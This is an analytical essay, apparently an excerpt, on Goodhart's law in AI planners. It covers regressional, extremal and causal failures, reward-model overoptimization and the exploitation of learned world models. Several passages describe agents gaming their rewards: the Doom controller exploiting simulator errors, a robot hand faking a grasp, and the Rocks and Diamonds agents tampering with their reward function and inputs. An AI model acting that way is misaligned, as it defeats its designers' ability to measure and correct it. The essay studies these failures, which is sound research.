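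Yudkowsky argues that an AI system would not fully fix the problem by treating its score as an estimate and improving it with experience. He puts a third quantity, T, between U and V. T is the formal target that the designers wrote down, which the system may not yet know how to evaluate. For a planner, T is the score that the specification would give to a plan's real outcomes. Learning brings U closer to T but doesn't narrow the gap between T and V, which is the designers' own mistake.

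In his example, the designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the system knows little about brains, so it treats human protests as evidence and is careful. Later it scans a brain in detail, concludes that giving people heroin best meets the formal target, and stops treating protests as informative. Its early caution came from ignorance about T, and it lost that caution as it learned.

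The shrinkage formula gives a similar result. Suppose the goal, the specification's noise and the forecasting noise each have a variance of 1, and the planner corrects only for forecasting noise. The top score among 100 plans is about 4.3. The planner shrinks it by a third and expects 2.9, but the correct expectation is 1.4. With perfect forecasts, the top score is 3.5 and the planner does not shrink it, but the plan is worth 1.8. Better forecasts improve the result but widen the gap between what the planner expects and what the designers get.

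### When a correction changes the choice

If every plan has the same amount of normal noise, shrinkage multiplies all the scores by the same k, which doesn't change their order. The planner picks the same plan but expects less from it.

When some scores are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which plan ranks highest. Suppose a familiar plan scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25, and an untried plan scores 3 with a noise variance of 4. If true values have a variance of 1, the corrected values are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the planner should prefer the familiar plan. Without the correction, it would tend to favour the plans it knows least about. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay shared on an effective altruism forum, cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general argument that the curse can lead people to predictably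 choose the wrong option if reliability differs enough between options.

Correction also matters when one alternative has a known value. If doing nothing is worth exactly 2, a plan that scores 3.5 looks better at first, but doing nothing looks better once the planner shrinks the plan's estimated value to 1.8.

Yudkowsky doubts that this remedy works when the search is very wide. The remedy relies on the planner's starting distribution and noise estimates, which can also be wrong. A plan whose noise the planner has badly underestimated keeps its high score after the correction, so the search will tend to find such plans.

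### Noise with heavy tails

So far the noise has been normal, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one plan in a thousand has an error that adds 10 to its score, and the rest have no noise. If true values are normal with a variance of 1, the proxy's correlation with the goal is still about 0.95. When a planner compares 100 plans, usually none has the error, and the plan it chooses has an average true value of 2.3. When it compares 1,000, at least one probably has the error and the planner chooses such a plan, so the average falls to 1.4.

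Because these slips are all the same size, searching even more plans helps again. Among 10,000 plans about ten have slips, the planner picks the best of the ten, and the average rises slightly to 1.5. If the noise were heavy-tailed, with slips of every size and larger ones only a little rarer, there would always be a bigger slip to find.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) explains why the tail matters. With normal distributions, a very large value of either V or X is so improbable that a high total most likely comes from fairly large values of both. With heavy tails, it most likely comes from one enormous value and one ordinary value. If the noise has the heavier tail, the enormous value will nearly always be noise.

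Two papers prove theorems about this. The first three rows below come from *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), and the last two from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). In these results, optimisation means accepting any option whose proxy exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. The goal and the noise are assumed to be independent.

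| Goal | Noise | Expected goal as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Finite average, no upper limit | Light tail | Rises without limit |
| Finite average, much lighter tail than the noise | Heavy tail | Returns to the average of all options |

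In the fourth row, "light tail" means that the probability of exceeding t + 1, divided by the probability of exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. The fifth row has two conditions. First, the noise must be *subexponential*, roughly meaning that when two independent draws of it have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for most of that sum. Second, for some p above 1, tᵖ times the probability that the goal exceeds t, divided by the probability that the noise exceeds t, must go to zero as t grows.

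When the noise is independent of the goal, more optimisation can leave the designers worse off than less optimisation would, but never worse off on average than a random choice would. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, proves this. For any fixed value of the noise, an option passes the threshold exactly when its goal value exceeds some level, and selecting such options cannot lower the average goal value.

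Without independence, there is no such floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is worse. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls without limit. Majka and colleagues also drop independence and reserve the word "strong" for cases where optimising the proxy drives the goal to its lowest possible value.

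Light tails don't guarantee a good result without independence either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is standard normal, and the noise is normal with a variance of 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high proxy value then almost always comes from noise, so the goal almost always lies between −1 and 1. They give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is 1, because within that range a higher goal needs less noise to reach the same proxy value. Their conclusion still holds, because the expected goal doesn't grow without limit as the proxy rises.

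Independence is therefore a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models, which are specifications learned from people's judgements, violate it. They sampled scores from two open language reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. If the errors were also independent, more optimisation would keep raising the true score. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that optimising a learned reward too hard lowers the true score. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in such models depend on how good the answer is.

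None of these theorems depends on where the noise comes from. A forecasting error and a loophole in the specification affect the search in the same way if they add the same amount to the score.

### Whether this is Goodhart's law at all

One could argue that regressional Goodhart doesn't belong in the taxonomy. Goodhart's law is about a measure that *stops* working, and here the measure was imperfect from the start. In the basketball example, a random seven-footer probably won't match the best player in the league, but he is still likely to be better than a random man of 6'3", so height still predicts skill. On this view, regressional Goodhart is only the familiar fact that one can't optimise perfectly with an imperfect measure.

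One reply is that people overestimate how much a good measure reveals about the best candidates. If proxy and goal are normal and have a correlation of 0.9, their correlation among the top 1 per cent by proxy is only about 0.54. With normal noise, this drop is an effect of looking at a narrow range. The noise is no larger there, each extra point of proxy still adds as much expected value, and the highest score is still the best choice. The only harm in that case is that people expect too much.

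Heavy-tailed noise is harder to dismiss, because past some point a higher proxy stops predicting a higher goal and may predict a lower one. For a bounded goal with power-law noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting more strictly than the top 14 per cent can be counterproductive even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

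## Why does extremal Goodhart fall on both sides?

With normal noise, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan overestimates its value but still makes the best available choice. In extremal Goodhart, the highest-scoring plan can be worse than a middling one, because the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at very high scores. The failure can occur in the planner's world model, which connects plans to outcomes, or in its specification, which connects outcomes to value. Designers usually fit or write both for ordinary cases, and a search for extreme scores can take either one beyond those cases. Researchers have produced this kind of failure in planners that predicted everything exactly and in planners that had the right reward.

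### Two ways for a relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call their two subtypes of extremal Goodhart *model insufficiency* and *change in regime*. In model insufficiency, one relation holds everywhere, but somebody has approximated it too simply. With G for the goal, M for the metric and s for a state of the system, they write

M = G(s) + G′(s)

Here G′ is best read as the error the simplification introduces, which is small in the states people have observed and larger elsewhere. The paper's example from machine learning is a curve fitted with too few terms. If the true relation is y = x − 0.01x³, the straight line y = x is off by only 4 per cent at x = 2, but at x = 10 it predicts 10 when the true value is zero.

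In a change of regime, the relation itself differs from one region to another:

G = M + x, if M ≤ a

G = M + y, if M > a

Someone who has learned the relation perfectly below the boundary a may still know nothing about it above a. Manheim and Garrabrant give two examples involving wind. Instruments may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were designed for, which changes the relation between measured speed and wind damage. The relation between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.

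Either subtype can affect either part of a planner. Suppose a planner chooses how high to fly a tethered wind turbine. If its world model extends a rule learned near the ground, it will mispredict the wind at great heights. Now suppose the world model predicts the wind correctly at every height, but the specification rewards height because higher turbines had always produced more power. The planner will fly the turbine too high while correctly predicting how little power it will produce. In both cases, the cause could be a real change in the atmosphere above some height, or a straight line that somebody fitted to a curved relationship.

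### An extreme dose of chlorine

The water plant can have both errors at once. Suppose its pump has four settings, and the plant's records cover only the lower two. In reality, each extra milligram of chlorine per litre halves the number of infections, but the engineers fit a straight line to their records, and the line reaches zero infections at the third setting. By-products cause no illness at the lower two settings, so few bacteria did mean safe water there, but at higher settings the by-products make people ill. The world model predicts these illnesses correctly, but the specification still subtracts points only for infections.

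| Dose (mg per litre) | Predicted infections | Real infections | Illnesses from by-products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 60 |

Suppose the planner breaks ties in favour of less chlorine. It expects no infections at a dose of either 3 or 4, so it chooses 3 and expects a score of zero. Instead, 35 people fall ill, compared with 20 at a dose of 2. The prediction error accounts for 10 of the 35 illnesses and the specification error for 25. The order in which we correct the errors doesn't matter here, because the model predicts the by-products correctly and the interaction term is zero.

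The straight line is a case of model insufficiency and the by-products are a change of regime, but it could easily have been the other way round. Above some dose, the water might taste so bad that households go back to untreated wells, which would be a change of regime in the dynamics. By-products might do a little harm at every dose, growing with the square of the dose. If the designers had rounded that harm down to zero, the model insufficiency would be in the specification.

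Correcting only the infection curve would make the outcome worse. The planner would correctly predict that a dose of 4 leaves five infections instead of ten, choose that dose, and make 65 people ill. Its wrong forecast had kept the dose lower. Correcting only the specification would bring the dose back to 2.

### When nothing is mispredicted

Extremal Goodhart can also occur without a fitted curve, because there are limits to what is possible. In one of Garrabrant's examples, U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a disc can occur. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 3, their correlation is 0.8, and we discard every point outside the disc U² + V² < 100. The discarded points are rare, so the correlation among the remaining ones is still about 0.78. But when U is close to 10, V must be close to 0.

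| U | Highest possible V | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Someone who draws a few hundred points and keeps the one with the highest U typically gets a U of about 7 and a V of about 5. With tens of thousands of points, U rises to about 9 and V falls to between 3 and 4. As the number of points grows further, the chosen point approaches U = 10, V = 0.

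Each point in the disc can represent the outcome of a plan, with U as its score and V as its true value. A planner could predict both coordinates of every point exactly and still choose the one near (10, 0), because its specification includes only U. More data about the outcomes would not change that choice, so this is purely a specification error. But if U were a world model's forecast of V, the same choice would result from a prediction error.

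### Leaving out something valuable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about limits of this kind. In their model, people value several features of the world, and the proxy covers only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs, and each feature has a lowest possible value, or floor. True utility and resource use both rise with every feature, and the proxy rises with every feature it covers. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its floor, because otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a covered one, and raise the proxy.

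Their example is a website that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four things its designers value: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, its best mix is about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If a site started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, maximizing the proxy would lower its true utility from 18 to 14.1.

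A stronger theorem about unlimited losses requires *compactness*, meaning that for any level of utility, the states within the resource limit that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, if one feature keeps being traded for another, utility eventually falls below that level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough.

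The website doesn't illustrate this well. Because the square of a negative number is positive, pushing well-being below zero would use up resources, so the loss stops at 14.1 however low the floors are. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), a philosophical study of the theorem, gives a better example. A state with happiness x and beauty y is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. With a floor of zero, optimising the proxy leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. If the floor for beauty is −10 instead, happiness rises only to 4.32 and utility falls to −5.7. Lowering beauty by the last few units adds almost no happiness, but it still raises the proxy, in which beauty has no weight.

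Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. With a floor of zero, a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 has a utility of 4, and optimising the proxy raises it to 4.25. It's too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If we squeeze x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states, compactness fails, but optimising the proxy leads to the same lopsided state as before.

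Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Under this condition, the proxy's optimum is never the best state. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they are now. A world that starts at x = 3 and y = 3 meets Actual Balance, because its utility of 6 is higher than that of any feasible state without beauty, but a world that starts at x = 2 and y = 2 does not.

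I find Actual Balance the more useful condition, since one can check it without knowing what the best possible world looks like.

 Neither condition says how soon the decline begins, because both concern only the state in which optimisation ends.

All these results assume that the optimiser can trade any feature against any other. Real actions usually change several features at once, and a weak optimiser may find only ways to raise advertising revenue that also keep the community happy. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find a way that doesn't. The model also contains no uncertainty, as Neth points out. The optimiser moves the world directly from one state to another, so it has no forecasts to get wrong, and any harm comes from the specification.

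### A wrong reward with exact predictions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often a wrong reward causes this rise and fall when the planner knows the dynamics exactly. They used small artificial environments: grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. In each one they computed policies by value iteration, which uses the true transition probabilities. They drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and made proxies by mixing in more and more of the other. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

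In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell. That figure depends on how the environments and rewards were generated, so it's a poor guide to how often rewards written by engineers would fail. But the experiments show that extremal failures can occur without a prediction error.

Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a flat-sided shape, and the total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. As pressure increases, the optimiser moves through the shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When it reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

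Suppose a delivery robot has 24 units of energy. A parcel takes 3 units to deliver and a letter takes 2. The designers value parcels and letters equally, but the proxy gives 2 points for a parcel and 1 for a letter. Starting from no deliveries, the proxy rises fastest if the robot adds two parcels for every letter. The robot runs out of energy at 6 parcels and 3 letters, with a proxy score of 15 and a true value of 9. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace letters with parcels. The robot ends with 8 parcels and no letters, for a proxy score of 16 and a true value of 8.

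The points for parcels and letters are wrong by the same amount throughout, so the proxy doesn't become less accurate at high scores. The true value falls because the robot has run out of energy and can raise its score only by giving up letters. The edge of Garrabrant's disc has the same effect.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early. If the designers can put an upper bound on how far the direction of the true reward differs from that of the proxy, the optimiser can stop before any reward within that bound starts to fall. The rule prevented the decline in every test, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

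### A correct reward with learned predictions

The reverse case appeared in an early experiment on learned world models. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. The reward was the number of time steps the player survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a neural network to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. They trained a small controller entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

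In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Survival time was still the right thing to reward, and these movements would have scored poorly if the network had predicted the deaths. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually fails because it visits states unlike those in the training data, where the network's predictions are wrong.

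They made the simulated game harder to exploit by raising its *temperature*, a setting that makes the predictions more random.

| Temperature | Score in the simulated game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures did no better than chance. The top row, at a temperature of 0.10, is a less clear case of extremal Goodhart because the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does. The model therefore mispredicts ordinary play too, and the controller doesn't have to search for a flaw. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example because the controller had to find the movements that caused them.

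This problem is now usually called *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it with the reward held fixed. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that when the set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, such a reversal exists unless the model ranks all policies correctly or either the model's ranking or the true ranking is trivial. This holds even among only the policies close to the best. However, a reversal may be tiny or involve two policies that the planner would never choose.

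The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces at any step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No reversal can exceed ε in both rankings if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to it, is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. Reaching 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, which means a model a hundred times as accurate.

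The same paper proves that you can redescribe any case of model exploitation as a case of a wrong reward in the true environment, by constructing a reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies. This doesn't always work in the other direction. If the reward depends only on which action the planner takes, and every policy chooses its actions without regard to the state, then a wrong reward can change the ranking but an error about where the actions lead can't.

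Recent tests of learned world models have found that planners exploit the models' errors unevenly. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the return that several planners predicted with the return they received. All predicted too much, by 2.05 to 2.19 points when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 points at 30 steps. Part of this gap arises because the system deliberately estimates later rewards on the high side, so the gap does not measure exploitation alone. The results were mixed on whether following the slope of the predicted score finds more errors than sampling plans at random. The planner that relied on slopes alone was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps but the least optimistic at 10. A hybrid of the two methods showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling did.

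*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step kept them small. Replanning does not always help much. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead and never checked the real outcome succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Observing the outcome and replanning after each step raised this only to 30 per cent. Looking thirty steps ahead, still without checking, raised it from 23 to 36 per cent, so a longer horizon can help even though errors build up along it.

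Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter to a planner. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) pairs imagined and real sequences from 26 Atari games and swaps in real frames to find which ones change the predicted return. The errors that mattered were concentrated at moments when the player scored or the game ended. A planner's uncertainty estimate may also miss such errors. In the driving simulations of *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), the imagined futures did not track obstacles reliably. The planner measured its uncertainty by the disagreement among several models, but this measure scored 0.52 at identifying obstacles, where guessing scores 0.5.

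### A learned reward

Language models usually get their reward from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Testing what happens under heavy optimisation would require many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used the labels to train and check smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised answers against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

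One of their methods was *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, and the gold score of the original answers set to zero on average, the gold score followed

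R(d) = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, the other method, the curve was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy, and for best-of-n, larger proxies had a smaller β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and fall to 1.16 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on new data up to n = 60,000.

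Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because the shrinkage formula then applies and a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score. Even heavy-tailed noise, if independent, could not push the gold score below its starting average, but the fitted best-of-n curve goes below that average once d exceeds α/β, if the curve holds that far.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The search then finds answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better. They also compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since a proxy that rewards length may leave out something else.

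More labels allow more optimisation, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. They prove this for a simple model in which the true rewards of the possible answers are independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so the best one can do is pick the best of those 2M. The average maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million would therefore raise the limit by only about 40 per cent.

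They then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more divergence than that risks over-optimising the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that larger language models and larger judges are both associated with higher gold scores. But it fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations, so the exact slopes may not hold for other systems.

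### Is a wrong forecast of approval a prediction error?

Researchers describe the failures of reward models in terms that fit both prediction errors and specification errors. Gao and colleagues treat them as failures outside the training distribution, as one would describe a bad forecast. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reward models break down in regions with little training data, but it calls a reward *misspecified* whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective.

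There is a good case for calling them specification errors. When a language model writes an answer, the outcome is the text itself, which the system has in full. The reward model then gives that known outcome the wrong score, which fits our definition of a specification error. More data about what the language model will write would not correct the score.

But if the designers' specification is that people should approve of the answers, then approval is part of the outcome, and the reward model is a forecast of it. If the model predicts that people will like a very long answer and they don't, that is a prediction error, and asking people about more long answers would correct it. The network, its training data and its mistake are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in whether they treat a person's verdict as part of the outcome or as part of the standard for judging it.

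People may also approve of something that isn't what they want, and this mismatch is a specification error on either description. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A perfect predictor of human approval would have rewarded the hand just as highly. Their experiment leaves out this mismatch because it treats the gold model's score as the truth by definition, so their curves measure only the error that can be described as either a prediction error or a specification error.

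The two kinds of error can also cause each other when a planner learns both its world model and its score. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) tests a cost, learned from real video frames, that estimates how far a state is from the goal. During planning, this cost is applied to imagined states, which the world model predicts. With an accurate world model, its error was only 3 per cent larger on imagined states than on real ones. With a less accurate model, it was 74 per cent larger, because the wrong predictions fell outside the range where the cost was reliable. Training the cost on both real and imagined states reduced the difference to 11 per cent without changing the world model.

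## Does causal Goodhart require a wrong model of cause and effect?

In causal Goodhart, the planner's own action creates the gap between proxy and goal, whereas in regressional and extremal Goodhart the gap exists before the planner acts, and the planner finds it by searching hard. Sometimes the planner creates the gap because it is wrong about cause and effect, which is a prediction error. But a planner can also raise a proxy while correctly predicting that the goal won't move.

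### Selecting and intervening

As the basketball example showed, causal Goodhart disappears when someone only selects among existing cases, and Garrabrant uses this as a test to distinguish it from the other three kinds. Similarly, an inspector who picks towns with clean water samples may find healthy residents, but a plant manager who makes the samples cleaner may not improve anyone's health.

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on an AI alignment forum, draws a similar distinction between two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on it and move on, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as a guided missile, gets a single path through the world, and each choice changes what it can do next. A planner combines them by selecting among plans inside its world model, then carrying one out with real consequences. Garrabrant's test must therefore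 apply to states of the world, not to plans. Every plan is already an intervention, so picking the best of a thousand doesn't protect against causal Goodhart.

The distinction also matters for reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues give their answer-length example a causal form, in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. They expect the effect in their experiments to look much like regressional Goodhart, with longer answers that are no better. But if informativeness causes both length and quality, picking the longest of several existing answers should still tend to yield an informative one. The problem is more serious when training changes how the language model writes, because the model can then add length without adding information.

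### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions by where they occur in the causal diagram. In the table, arrows run from cause to effect. The examples of test training and altered grades are theirs, and the middle one is invented.

| What the regulator sets | Diagram before the intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shared cause | Goal ← X → Metric | A teacher trains general test-taking skills |
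| An intermediary | Goal → X → Metric | A teacher hands out the exam answers |
| The metric itself | Any link between goal and metric | A teacher changes the grades |

Handing out answers or changing grades raises the metric and leaves learning where it was. (If students change their own grades, Manheim and Garrabrant count the failure as adversarial.)

Training a shared cause is different because it can raise the goal as well. Suppose a student's score on each of two tests is the sum of test-taking skill and an independent part specific to that test, and that skill and the independent parts each have a variance of 1. The two scores then have a correlation of 0.5, and the top scorer among 100 students on one test will be about 1.8 points above average on the other. If training brings everyone to the same high level of skill, both averages rise, but the correlation falls to zero. Picking the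 best scorer on one test then gains nothing on the other, so the first test is no longer an informative proxy. That is a loss only to someone who still wants to use it, and Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall result need not be worse than before.

A wrong causal model doesn't produce causal Goodhart by itself, either. A university might believe that doing well on the first test *causes* students to do well on the second. If it admits high scorers without trying to raise anyone's score, it will still get students who are better than average on both tests, though they will do less well on the second than their first scores suggested, as in regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant classify such mistakes as regressional or extremal when the regulator selects without intervening, and *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* makes the same point.

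### A dog that presses the barometer

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) gives a clear example of causal Goodhart as a prediction error. A dog in Scotland wants a walk and has to decide whether to wear its coat. Air pressure determines the chance of sunshine, but the dog can't observe pressure directly. It can see a barometer and press a button that sets the reading to "high".

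A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points, and a walk in the rain with a coat earns 4. Walking in the wrong clothing loses 8 points in either weather, and each period spent waiting or pressing the button loses 1. The barometer shows the pressure correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the weather matches what the pressure implies 90 per cent of the time. The chance of sunshine after a genuine high reading is therefore 82 per cent. If pressure varies independently from one period to the next, the chance of sunshine after pressing the button is 50 per cent.

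Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem, ten times each. DQN, which learns from a memory of past steps, always ended up pressing the button when the reading was low and then going out without a coat. It earned 2.05 points on average. A2C, which learns only from its current behaviour, waited for a genuine high reading every time and earned 4.15. Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN's memory didn't record whether the dog had pressed the button earlier, so rewards after genuine readings got mixed up with rewards after false ones.

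The rewards describe exactly what the dog wants, so there is no specification error. DQN has no explicit world model, but it estimates how much reward will follow each action, and it overestimated the reward for a walk after pressing the button. When Ashton let DQN observe the pressure, it found the best strategy in all ten runs.

Ashton contrasts this with most known failures of AI systems, in which a system learns to maximise the metric instead of the programmer's real goal. He suggests one possible exception, the Doom controller that learned to stop simulated monsters from firing. The previous section treated that controller as an extremal failure. Both labels fit, because its movements took the model into unfamiliar states and also interfered with the simulated link between playing well and surviving.

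### Windmills and foresight

Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal Goodhart "does not require any uncertainty", nor any incorrect understanding of the relationships. But two pages later they attribute it to mistaken or missing understanding of causal effects, or to a simple lack of foresight. These statements are hard to reconcile unless we distinguish the collapse of a relationship from the harm the collapse causes.

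Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Many windmills in one area slow the wind, so the earlier relationship between site and power no longer holds. To use invented numbers, suppose a survey found the same wind at ten sites in an area. A single windmill would produce 10 units of power, but with n windmills, each would produce only 11 − n.

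A planner that trusts the survey builds ten windmills, expects 100 units and gets 10, which is a prediction error. Another planner predicts the output perfectly, but its specification adds up the surveyed wind speeds at the sites it uses. It also builds ten and gets 10 units, as it predicted, so the error is in the specification. A planner with the same perfect model and a specification that counts power would build five and get 30 units, the most the area can produce.

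Even those five windmills produce 6 units each instead of the 10 that the survey implied. The old relationship has collapsed although the planner understood everything, and nobody is worse off for it. So Manheim and Garrabrant are right that the collapse doesn't require a misunderstanding. But the designers lose out only if the planner wrongly predicts the effect of its action or wrongly scores that effect. A lack of foresight counts as a wrong prediction. A builder may know exactly how windmills slow the wind but never work out what ten of them would do, and the prediction for that plan is then still wrong.

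### Rocks and diamonds

A planner can knowingly raise its proxy without moving the goal if it has access to the machinery that produces its own score. This case is more realistic than the wind-speed example, since few people would write a specification that rewards surveyed wind speeds. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies it in a small grid world called Rocks and Diamonds. An agent pushes objects around, and its intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks.

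In one version, two tiles on the grid hold the points awarded for a rock and for a diamond. Standing on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The reward function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, but the agent can correct it by visiting the user's tile. An optimal standard agent instead sets both values to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it would receive 3 points per step, while the intended reward function would give −1.

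Everitt and colleagues call this *tampering with the reward function*. The other kind is *tampering with its inputs*, where the function stays the same but receives false information. In their second version, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

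An optimal agent in either version predicts every step correctly, including where the real rocks and diamonds will end up. Its action raises the reward along a causal path that doesn't pass through what the user cares about. This is causal Goodhart without a wrong model of cause and effect, and the agent needs an accurate model to find the path.

Tampering counts as a specification error under the definition for a planner, even though the designers may have written "count the diamonds" and meant exactly that. The definition concerns the score that the planner actually uses, and the formula the designers wrote may be faultless and still not be what the planner is maximising. If the planner maximises the number its scoring machinery will produce, it gives a high score to outcomes in which it has altered the machinery, and the designers give those outcomes a low value. Africa and Ting (2025),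 in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, instead distinguish tampering from misspecification. They say that an ordinary misspecified reward measures what its designers built it to measure, which turns out to be the wrong thing, whereas in *wireheading* the agent interferes with the measurement.

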